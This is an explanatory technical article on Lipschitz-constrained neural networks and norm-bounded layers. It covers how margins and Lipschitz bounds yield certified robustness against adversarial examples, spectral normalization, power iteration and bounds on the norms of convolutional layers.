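# Lipschitz-constrained neural networks and norm-bounded layers

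## What is a Lipschitz constant, and why bound it?

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network has a proven limit on how far its output can move relative to how far its input moves. If the limit is 3, two inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.3 apart. Designers usually obtain this limit by building the network from norm-bounded layers, each of which can stretch distances by at most a known factor, and multiplying those factors. The main use is in classification, where running the network once on an image gives both a prediction and a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can change the prediction.

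### Adversarial examples

A neural-network classifier turns a list of numbers (for an image, its pixel values) into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that image classifiers fail on some inputs that look ordinary, and named these inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The network labels the picture correctly, but a small, well-chosen change to the pixels makes it give a different label, even though a human cannot tell the two pictures apart. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), notes that Biggio and colleagues found the same weakness independently. These changes take little computation to find, but random noise rarely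 has the same effect unless it is much larger.

Adversarial training, the best-known defence against adversarial attacks, generates altered images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The search for the worst alteration is only approximate, so a better search may find others that still fool the network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine published defences that came without proofs, and defeated six completely and one partially.

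A certificate is a proof that no alteration to a given input smaller than a certain distance changes the prediction, including alterations nobody has thought of yet. Brau and colleagues stress that a network can be robust without being certifiable, because it may be hard to fool and still offer no way to prove it. A plain linear classifier is easy to certify, since a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. If the network misclassifies an input, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for every input within the certified distance.

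### From one dimension to many

Take the function f(x) = 3x + 1. Move x by any amount and f(x) moves by exactly three times as much, so its Lipschitz constant is 3. For a curve the steepest point counts: sin x has slopes between −1 and 1, so its constant is 1, even though it is flat at the crests. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because it gets steeper without end, but between −5 and 5 its slope never exceeds 10, and there its constant is 10. In general, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

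|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y. Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician, published a condition of this form in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. No derivative appears in it, so functions with corners qualify. ReLU, a very common nonlinear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone; it has a corner at zero and a constant of 1.

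Any number above L also satisfies the inequality. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that does, while a Lipschitz bound is any number that someone has proved to be large enough. The sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, shows the difference. Earlier work gave its constant as 1, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) proved in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, that it is 1/4. The earlier figure is a valid bound but four times too large, so a guarantee based on it would hold but cover only a quarter of the distance it could. A global bound holds for all inputs, while a local bound, like the 10 for x², holds only in a stated region.

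An image is a vector, or list of numbers, so measuring the distance between two images requires a norm, which is a measure of a vector's length. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the size of the largest single entry. The two can differ greatly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, holds 3,072 numbers. If each number is scaled to run from 0 to 1, raising all of them by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale, is a change of size 1/255 (about 0.004) in the maximum norm and √3072/255 (about 0.22) in the Euclidean norm.

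The definition of the Lipschitz constant extends to vectors by replacing absolute values with norms, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖. The value of L depends on the norm, which for these networks is usually Euclidean. A "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores satisfy this inequality. The predicted class does not, because it jumps from one class to another at a boundary.

### The constant of a linear layer

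Most of a typical network's adjustable numbers are in layers of the form f(x) = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed offset. The offset cancels when we subtract the outputs for two inputs x and y, so the outputs differ by W(x − y). The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector v, or the maximum of ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. This factor is the norm of the matrix.

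In Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. Every matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … that it sends to mutually perpendicular output directions, stretching the i-th by a factor σᵢ, the i-th singular value. For example, an invertible square matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes. If a vector of length 1 has components c₁, c₂, … along the input directions, the squares of the components add up to 1, so the squared length of the output, σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …, is a weighted average of the squared singular values. This average cannot exceed the largest squared singular value, and it reaches that maximum when the vector points along the corresponding input direction.

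The size of the individual weights is a poor guide to a linear layer's Lipschitz constant. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has no entry above 1, yet its spectral norm is about 1.62. The maximum norm makes the calculation easier, since the constant is then the largest sum of absolute values along a row, which is 2 for this matrix. Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, are also linear, and Luo and colleagues state the same result for them. The relevant norm is that of the whole map from input image to output image, not that of the small grid.

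### Layers in sequence

A network applies its layers one after another. Let g be one layer and f the next, and write Lip(f) for the Lipschitz constant of f. Then for any inputs x and y,

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(y))‖ ≤ Lip(f) · ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g) · ‖x − y‖.

The left-hand inequality is the definition applied to f, with g(x) and g(y) as its inputs, and the right-hand one is the definition applied to g. It follows that

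Lip(f∘g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g),

where f∘g means "first g, then f". Repeating the step for a network F with K layers gives Lip(F) ≤ Lip(f₁) · Lip(f₂) · … · Lip(f_K). This is the product bound. If the network alternates linear layers with ReLU, whose constant is 1, the product bound is simply the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is easy to compute, but it can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. The bound is loose because it multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, even though there may be no single input direction that every layer stretches the most. In ordinary trained networks, it is loose enough that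 the robustness certificates derived from it are very small.

The product bound can grow quickly with depth. For twenty layers that each have a constant of 2, it exceeds one million. Most designs in the field therefore make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1. The product is then at most 1 at any depth, so the whole network is also 1-Lipschitz.

Fixing the constant at 1 sounds more restrictive than it is. Multiply the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by 5, and the result has a constant of at most 5; conversely, any function with a constant of 5 is five times some 1-Lipschitz function. The multiplication changes no prediction, since the highest score stays the highest. It buys no extra protection either, because the certified distance depends on the lead of the top score over the runner-up divided by the Lipschitz bound, and rescaling multiplies both by 5. (Whether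 norm-bounded layers can produce every 1-Lipschitz function in the first place is a separate and harder question.)

### Clean and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. An input's certified radius is the distance within which the network's prediction provably does not change. Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 620 of those 800 have a certified radius of at least 0.14, its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at 0.14 is 62%.

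Certified accuracy never overstates robustness if the proof is sound, but it may understate it, since an image can be safe against perturbations much larger than its certificate covers. Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness, because an attack can miss an adversarial example. The true share of images that are both correctly classified and safe lies between the two figures.

For CIFAR-10, the usual radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 in Euclidean distance, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The 36/255 radius goes back to *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong et al., 2018), which chose it to give a Euclidean ball roughly the volume of a maximum-norm ball of radius 2/255. The match is loose, since the exact volume formula, applied to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, gives a radius of about 54/255. The other two radii are double and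 triple the first. An attacker limited to a radius of 36/255 can shift one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255, or shift every value in the image by about two thirds of a step. At 108/255, the even shift is just under two steps per value.

### Other ways to get a guarantee

Formal verification takes a finished network and uses a solver to try to prove that no alteration within a given distance changes the prediction. A complete verifier can in principle always settle the question, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the running time can rise steeply as the network grows. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), judged the early formulations usable only on small networks, and Li, Xie and Li, in *SoK* (2020), found that complete or tight methods for general networks had reached only CIFAR-10-sized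 models. Faster verifiers solve a relaxed problem and sometimes return no answer. Randomized smoothing works with any network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, has the network classify each copy, takes the majority vote, and derives a guaranteed radius from the size of the majority. It handled ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, early on, but every prediction takes many runs of the network, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A higher probability requires more runs. A Lipschitz-constrained network needs a single run and its guarantee is deterministic, but it has to be specially designed and trained, and for years such networks stayed small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, in *LipNeXt* (2026), reported that most earlier systems had 32 million parameters or fewer, and they themselves trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion.

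### History

Szegedy and colleagues used the product bound to look for an explanation of adversarial examples. They bounded each layer of a trained image classifier separately and found large values. Large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but small bounds would rule them out, as Szegedy and colleagues noted. Virmaux and Scaman, in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), credit them with the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. Researchers then began to constrain the constant as well as measure it. In 2017 Cisse and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1. A year later Miyato and colleagues divided each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm to train image generators, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* included the certificate in the training loss. In 2019 Anil,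 Lucas and Grosse introduced an activation function, the nonlinear step between linear layers, designed for such networks. After a decade of this work, Brau and colleagues divide the subject into two tasks, which are building networks with a known Lipschitz constant and training them so that the top score leads by enough to make the certificates useful.

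## How does a margin become a robustness certificate?

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. It measures how far ahead the winner is at one input, but not how quickly that lead disappears when the input changes. A Lipschitz bound limits the speed. If a network's scores have a Euclidean Lipschitz bound L, no perturbation shorter than

margin / (√2 · L)

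can change the prediction. L is fixed once training ends and the margin comes straight from the scores, which is why a single run of the network is enough.

### Where the √2 comes from

Let F(x) be the list of scores for an input x, let y be the predicted class, and let j be any rival class. Add a perturbation δ to the input. The score of y changes by some amount a and the score of j by some amount b. Both are entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so

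a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The gap between the two scores changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the square of a − b is at most 2(a² + b²), and therefore

|a − b| ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖.

In the worst case, the score of y falls by L‖δ‖/√2, the score of j rises by the same amount, and no other score changes. The gap between y and j then shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖. At x, the score of y exceeds every other score by at least the margin, so no other class can overtake y if √2 · L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the certificate in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. It holds only if L is a true upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and errors in computer arithmetic can violate this condition.

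The scores here are the raw ones, before softmax converts them into probabilities. Softmax preserves their order, so a certificate for the raw scores also covers the final prediction.

A cruder argument gives a factor of 2 instead of √2, because each score can change by at most L‖δ‖ and so the gap can change by at most twice that. The factor of √2 is possible because L‖δ‖ limits the change in the whole output vector, so two scores can't both change by that much at once. Some networks have no such shared limit. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), Li, Haque and colleagues discuss an earlier design that used a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each of ten classes. A perturbation of size ε can then lower one score by ε and raise another by ε, so the margin has to exceed 2ε to certify a radius of ε.

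### A worked example

Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, so the margin is 0.7. If L = 1, the certified radius is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495, larger than the three usual CIFAR-10 radii (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). The guarantee ends at 0.495 because a perturbation of that size could lower the top score by 0.35 and raise the second by 0.35, tying them at 1.75. With a separate network per class, each with L = 1, the radius would be 0.7/2 = 0.35, too small to certify the prediction at 0.42.

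If L = 10, the radius is 0.0495 and the input passes none of them. The certificate is the same whether 10 is the network's true Lipschitz constant or a loose bound on a much smaller one.

A large margin therefore guarantees little robustness without a small L. Brau and colleagues mapped the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-56 (a widely used type of network, here with 56 layers) and a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the smallest usual radius. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance, although this corresponds to a margin of only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. On average the ResNet lost about 146 units of margin per unit of distance, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network can lose at most 1.41. This is a single image, and a 1-Lipschitz network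 can also have margins close to zero, so its training has to enlarge them.

The formula doesn't use the true class, so a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same scores and labels everything a cat never changes its prediction. Its true radius is infinite at every input, but it is right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* warns that constant functions become optimal if the user demands an extremely large radius.

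### Other norms

The same argument works for other ways of measuring distance. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute entries raised to the power p. The Euclidean norm is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. If L is a Lipschitz bound with the ℓp norm on both the input and the scores, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

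margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Only the step from a and b to the gap changes. Hölder's inequality gives |a| + |b| ≤ 2^(1/q) · (|a|^p + |b|^p)^(1/p), which is at most 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖. For p = 2, the factor 2^(1/q) is √2, as before. For the maximum norm, q = 1 and the factor is 2, because that norm limits only the largest single change, so both scores can move by the full amount. For p = 1, the factor is 1, because the norm already adds the two changes together. A Euclidean bound L cannot be used directly in the maximum-norm formula.

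Converting a finished Euclidean certificate to the maximum norm shrinks its radius from r to r/√n for an input of n numbers, because small changes to every number add up. Tsuzuku and colleagues reached a median Euclidean radius of 1.02 on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixel images. This radius converts to 0.036 in the maximum norm. They acknowledged that Kolter and Wong, using the same network and a slower method designed for the maximum norm, had reported a guarantee at 0.1 for more than 94% of the images.

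### Bounding each pair of classes

The denominator √2 · L is the same for every rival, even though some scores can close the gap faster than others. The last layer of the network contains enough information to treat them separately. Write the scores as F(x) = W g(x) + b, where g is everything before the last layer and has Lipschitz bound L_g. Row wᵢ of the matrix W produces the score of class i, so

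F_y(x) − F_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · g(x) + b_y − b_j.

If the input moves by δ, g(x) moves by at most L_g‖δ‖, and the gap changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · L_g‖δ‖. The certified radius is then

the minimum, over all rivals j, of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (L_g · ‖w_y − w_j‖).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* also contains this version, and Tsuzuku and colleagues used it for their experiments. This version is never worse than the simple certificate with L = L_g · ‖W‖₂, because ‖w_y − w_j‖ is at most √2 · ‖W‖₂. The bound holds because w_y − w_j is the transpose of W applied to a vector with 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, and that vector has length √2.

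The pairwise certificate can be much better than the simple one. Adding the same vector u to every row of W raises every score by u · g(x), so no gap or prediction changes. The differences between rows also stay the same, and so does the pairwise certificate. But a large u can make the spectral norm of W arbitrarily large, which shrinks the simple certificate.

When the denominators differ, checking only the runner-up is no longer enough. Suppose the scores are again 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, L_g = 1, the first two rows differ by a vector of length 0.5, and the first and third differ by one of length 1.9. The runner-up gives a radius of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The third class trails by 1.8, but that gap can close almost four times as fast, so the radius is only 1.8/1.9 ≈ 0.95. A program that checked only the runner-up would certify 1.4, even though a perturbation of length 1 might change the prediction to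 the third class.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds this check into the network. Each class i has its own Lipschitz bound Kᵢ on its score. To test a radius ε when the predicted class is y, the network adds (Kᵢ + K_y)ε to the score of every other class i and assigns the highest result to an extra class that means "not certified". If the extra class wins, the network abstains. The sum Kᵢ + K_y is pessimistic because it assumes that the predicted class's score falls at its maximum rate while the rival's score rises at its maximum rate. The paper also gives a tighter variant that bounds the difference between the two scores directly. Some abstentions are unavoidable because any continuous score function that predicts more than one class has inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary.

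### Last-layer normalization

The pairwise certificate also allows a less restrictive last layer. Designers had usually required the rows of W to be perpendicular vectors of length 1 to keep the whole network 1-Lipschitz. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argued in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that this makes learning difficult when there are many classes. If training turns one class's row to raise that class's score, every other row has to turn too. With 100 classes, each row must stay perpendicular to 99 others, and an update that helps one class can destroy what the network has learned about others.

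They dropped the requirement and certified with the row differences instead. But when they left W entirely free, training often produced very long rows, which made the differences large and the certificates small. They therefore rescale each row to length 1 but let it point in any direction, which they call last-layer normalization. The network as a whole may no longer be 1-Lipschitz, but the proof only applies that condition to the layers before the last. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the change raised the clean accuracy of a network called LipConvnet-15 by 4.80 percentage points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.71. The rise in both suggests that requiring perpendicular rows was a needless restriction in this case.

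### Certificates from local slopes

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived a guarantee from gradients in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, a year before *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The gradient of a score gap at a point gives the direction in which the gap grows fastest, and its length gives the rate. The total change in the gap between x and x + δ is the integral of the slope along the straight line joining them, so it cannot exceed ‖δ‖ times the steepest slope on that line.

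Hein and Andriushchenko draw a ball of radius R around x, bound the steepest slope of each gap inside it, divide each gap by its bound, and take the smallest result over all rivals. The answer cannot exceed R, because nothing is known about slopes outside the ball. A larger ball raises this cap but may contain steeper slopes, so the theorem uses whichever R gives the largest radius:

max over R of min { R, min over j of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (steepest slope of F_y − F_j within R of x) }.

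This is a local bound. Hein and Andriushchenko thought a global bound was unsuitable because their ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a global bound would reflect only the sharp transitions. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. But they calculated local bounds only for kernel methods (an older family of classifiers) and for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation required rises rapidly with depth.

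Leino and colleagues proved that if local bounds certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε, another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those inputs and whose global bound certifies all of them. Two certified inputs with different predictions must lie more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and need both labels. The new classifier can therefore place a boundary between them and use a score that rises steadily with distance from that boundary, without sharp transitions. Leino and colleagues add that training may not find such a classifier.

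### When the certificate equals the true distance

Consider two classes and a single score, the difference F = F₁ − F₂, which is zero on the decision boundary. Suppose that this difference is itself 1-Lipschitz, so that no √2 is needed. If z is the boundary point nearest to x, then F(z) = 0 and

|F(x)| = |F(x) − F(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖.

The certificate |F(x)| is therefore at most the true distance. The two are equal only if the score falls at the full rate of 1 along the entire straight line from x to z. For example, if the boundary is 1 away and the score falls at a rate of 1 over the first half of the line and 0.2 over the second, the certificate is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

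The signed distance function makes the certificate exact. Its value is the distance to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that this function is 1-Lipschitz. For two inputs on the same side, one route from x to the boundary goes through y, so the distances of x and y to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − y‖. For inputs on opposite sides, the line between them crosses the boundary, so their two distances add up to at most ‖x − y‖. (The line has to stay within the set of allowed inputs, as it does for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.)

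Béthune and colleagues used the same function in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) to prove that every two-class classifier whose class regions are closed sets has a 1-Lipschitz score with the same predictions and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. The exceptions include points with more than one nearest boundary point, where the gradient has no single direction. Exact certificates are therefore possible in principle for any such classifier. Linear classifiers already have them under Hein and Andriushchenko's formula, because the slope of each gap is the same everywhere. Brau and colleagues use the name "signed distance classifiers" for neural network designs that aim for a gradient of length exactly 1. Béthune, Novello and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network towards a signed distance function in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz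 Neural Networks* (2023). To recognise members of one class without examples of anything else, they trained the network to separate the data from artificial points that fill the space around it.

Most networks have gradients of varying length and a bound L that is larger than the true constant, and both make their certificates smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the size of each effect on their small MNIST network, using the largest gradients they could find to estimate the true constants and the smallest successful attack to estimate the true distance. After ordinary training, the calculated bound was about 40 times the estimated global constant, which was 1.13 times the estimated local constant. The attacks were 1.82 times the size that the local constant implied. The median certificate was 0.012, while the median successful attack had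 size 0.97. After training with the certificate in the loss, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, larger than the median successful attack on the ordinary network.

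## How does spectral normalization bound a layer?

Spectral normalization divides a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm. The new matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. The calculation is fast enough to repeat at every training step. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to make image generators easier to train, not to certify robustness.

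In a generative adversarial network, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a critic, or discriminator, learns to tell these images from real ones. The generator improves by following the gradient of the critic's output. If the sets of real and generated images do not overlap, some critic can separate them perfectly. Its output is then flat around each image, so the gradient is zero and the generator stops learning. In other cases, the gradient of the best critic can be arbitrarily large. Miyato and colleagues therefore allowed only critics with a limited Lipschitz constant.

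An earlier method, the gradient penalty, measures the critic's gradient at points between real and generated images and penalizes any length other than 1. This controls the gradient only near those points, which move as the generator changes. Spectral normalization instead limits the weight matrices, so its bound holds at every input. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues reported an inception score of 7.42 with spectral normalization and 6.68 for an established design with the gradient penalty. The inception score is an automatic measure of image quality and variety, and real images reach 11.24.

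### Power iteration

Computing all the singular values of W at every training step would be slow. Power iteration estimates only the largest. It uses two vectors of length 1, u on the output side of the layer and v on the input side, and starts from a random u. One round has two updates:

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖

u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

The estimate of the spectral norm is then σ = uᵀWv, which equals ‖Wv‖.

Each multiplication by W or Wᵀ scales the part of the vector along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ. The part along the largest direction therefore grows relative to the rest, until u and v both point almost exactly along it. For example, suppose W has 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and u starts at (0.6, 0.8). After one round, u is about (0.997, 0.083) and the estimate of the largest singular value, 2, is 1.904. After two rounds, the estimate is 1.9996. Convergence is much slower if the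 two largest singular values are nearly equal.

The estimate can't exceed the true norm, because v has length 1 and W stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm. Dividing by an estimate that is too small leaves a matrix with a norm above 1. In the example, stopping after one round would leave a norm of 2/1.904 ≈ 1.05.

A single training step changes W only slightly, so the u from the previous step is close to the right direction for the new W. Miyato and colleagues therefore start each step from the stored u, and they found one round per step sufficient. The norms they measured during training mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, although two of the seven convolutional layers were off by more than 0.1 at the beginning. On the 48 by 48 pixel images of the STL-10 benchmark, training took only slightly longer than without normalization.

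### What the division does to the other directions

Spectral normalization replaces the layer's weight matrix W with W/σ(W), where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W. If W has singular values 2 and 0.5, the new matrix has 1 and 0.25. The division brings the largest singular value down to 1, but it also halves the smaller one, which was already below 1. Clipping the singular values at 1 would leave the 0.5 unchanged, but it requires computing all the singular values, not only the largest.

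Miyato and colleagues considered it an advantage that spectral normalization keeps the proportions between singular values. They argued that a penalty pushing every singular value towards 1 forces the critic to give equal weight to features it should discard. When they widened the critic's last layers on STL-10, results deteriorated with the penalty but not with spectral normalization. At the original width and with equal training, however, the penalty scored higher on STL-10 (8.56 against 8.28).

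For certification, it helps to keep all of a layer's singular values near the bound. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, objected that spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value, so gradients can shrink as they pass back through the layer and the network may not use all the slope that its Lipschitz bound allows. Suppose two layers each have singular values 1 and 0.25. If the directions they scale by 0.25 line up, two inputs that differ by 1 in that direction give outputs that differ by only 1/16. The certified radius is still the margin divided by the full bound of 1, so it is very small for any class difference that lies in this direction.

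### The effect on the gradient

The optimizer updates the original W, while the loss depends on the normalized matrix W̄ = W/σ(W). Training must therefore differentiate through the division. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W̄. Miyato and colleagues showed that the gradient with respect to W is

(1/σ) · (G − λuvᵀ),

where u and v are the singular vectors for the largest singular value, and λ is the sum of the products of matching entries of G and W̄.

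The term λuvᵀ comes from the change in σ. In the earlier example, W has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal. If G has −1 in the first diagonal position and zeros elsewhere, the loss would fall if the first entry of W̄ grew, and λ = −1. The two terms then cancel and the gradient is zero, which is correct because W̄ keeps its first entry at 1 however large the first entry of W becomes.

Now suppose the loss would fall if the second entry of W̄ grew. G has −1 in the second position, λ is −0.25, and the gradient has diagonal entries 0.125 and −0.5. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the 2 and raises the 0.5. The weak direction can therefore recover during training if that lowers the loss, but the method does not guarantee it.

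The gradient is also perpendicular to W when both are flattened into vectors, because multiplying W by a positive constant leaves W̄ unchanged, so the loss has no slope in that direction. In the last example, 2 × 0.125 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.

### Penalties and projections

A year earlier, Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, had added the spectral norms to the loss. Their penalty is

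(λ/2) · (σ(W₁)² + σ(W₂)² + … + σ(W_K)²),

where λ is now a fixed number that sets the strength of the penalty. Its gradient for one layer is λσuvᵀ, which they estimated by the same power iteration with a stored vector. The penalty reduces only the largest singular value. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, penalizes the sum of all the squared singular values and so shrinks every direction.

The penalty was meant to improve accuracy on unseen data, and in some settings it did. With batches of 4,096 images, a DenseNet reached 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better than the penalty.

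A penalty only encourages a small norm. Training settles where reducing the norm further would raise the classification loss more than it lowers the penalty, and nobody knows in advance where that will be. Multiplying the norms measured after training still gives a valid bound, but it may be too large to certify anything. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) also pointed out that the penalty adds the layers' norms, while the Lipschitz bound multiplies them.

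Gouk and colleagues set a hard limit λ for each layer. After every update, they replace W by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

If the matrix's norm exceeds λ, the projection scales the matrix down so that its norm equals λ. Otherwise the matrix is unchanged. A network with d such layers has a Lipschitz bound of λ^d. The scaling happens after the update, so the gradient has no correction term like the one in spectral normalization.

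| Method | Singular values 2 and 0.5 become | Singular values 0.8 and 0.2 become | Bound on the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.25 | Guaranteed if the computed norm is correct |
| Projection with limit 1 | 1 and 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.2 | Guaranteed if the computed norm is correct |
| Spectral-norm penalty | Unknown in advance | Unknown in advance | Encouraged only |

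The condition in the last column matters for Euclidean distance, where Gouk and colleagues also use power iteration. They acknowledge that it underestimates the layer's Lipschitz constant. For the maximum norm, they compute the constant exactly.

### The norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer stores its weights as a kernel, a small grid of numbers for each pair of input and output channels. Yoshida and Miyato flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and run power iteration on it, as do Miyato and colleagues. But this matrix describes what the layer does to one small window of the image, and the norm of the whole map from image to image can be larger than the matrix's norm.

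A 3 by 3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and every weight equal to 1/3 flattens to a single row of nine entries. The norm of this row is √(9 × 1/9) = 1, so spectral normalization does not change it. If every pixel of an image is 1 and the image wraps around at the edges, applying the kernel makes every output pixel 9 × 1/3 = 3. The layer triples the norm of this input, and its Lipschitz constant is 3.

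The layer's norm and the flattened kernel's norm bound each other. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) describes how software can carry out a convolution by copying out every window of the image and then multiplying each window by the flattened kernel. With a k by k kernel that moves one pixel at a time, each pixel appears in at most k² windows, so the copying multiplies the squared length of the input by at most k², and its length by at most k. The multiplication then stretches the result by at most R, the norm of the flattened kernel, so the layer's norm is at most k · R.

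The layer's norm is also at least R. To see this, choose the window that the flattened kernel stretches most, place it in an otherwise black image, and look at the output for that window alone. It is already R times as long as the input, and the other output pixels can only add to the length. Hence

R ≤ norm of the convolution ≤ k · R.

A kernel with equal weights reaches the upper limit. A kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere copies the image unchanged and reaches the lower limit.

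Miyato and colleagues noted that the true norm depends on the step size and the padding at the image's edges, but regarded the difference as a fixed factor. For an image generator this may do little harm. For a certificate the factors multiply. Their standard critic has four 3 by 3 layers that move one pixel at a time and three 4 by 4 layers that move two. The possible excess is 3 for each of the former and 2 for each of the latter, because a pixel then appears in at most four windows. Even with perfect power iteration, the bound that follows for these seven layers is 3⁴ × 2³ = 648. Certifying with L = 1 could overstate the radius. (The tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes the method as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself, which would avoid the problem, but the original paper uses the flattened kernel.)

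### Bounding the true norm

Dividing the kernel by k · R guarantees that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, but it can shrink the layer by a factor of k more than necessary. In 2021 Singla and Feizi proved four bounds of this type, each based on a different way to flatten the kernel, and proposed using the smallest.

Gouk and colleagues instead run power iteration on the convolution itself. They replace multiplication by W with the convolution, and multiplication by Wᵀ with the transposed convolution that backpropagation already uses, so the vector v is a whole image. This automatically accounts for stride and padding, though the estimate still approaches the norm from below. They also compared the true and flattened norms for randomly chosen single filters, and the two differed greatly every time.

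The largest singular value can be calculated exactly when the image wraps around at its edges. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, used the fact that such a convolution does not mix spatial frequencies. With one channel, the layer multiplies each wave pattern by a number, and the absolute values of these numbers are the singular values. With m channels, each frequency has an m by m matrix, and the layer's singular values are those of all these matrices together. For the kernel of equal weights, the largest singular value is 3, the sum of the weights, and it belongs to the constant image. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) gives simple bounds for layers with a single input or output channel, and these bounds are exact when all the weights are positive.

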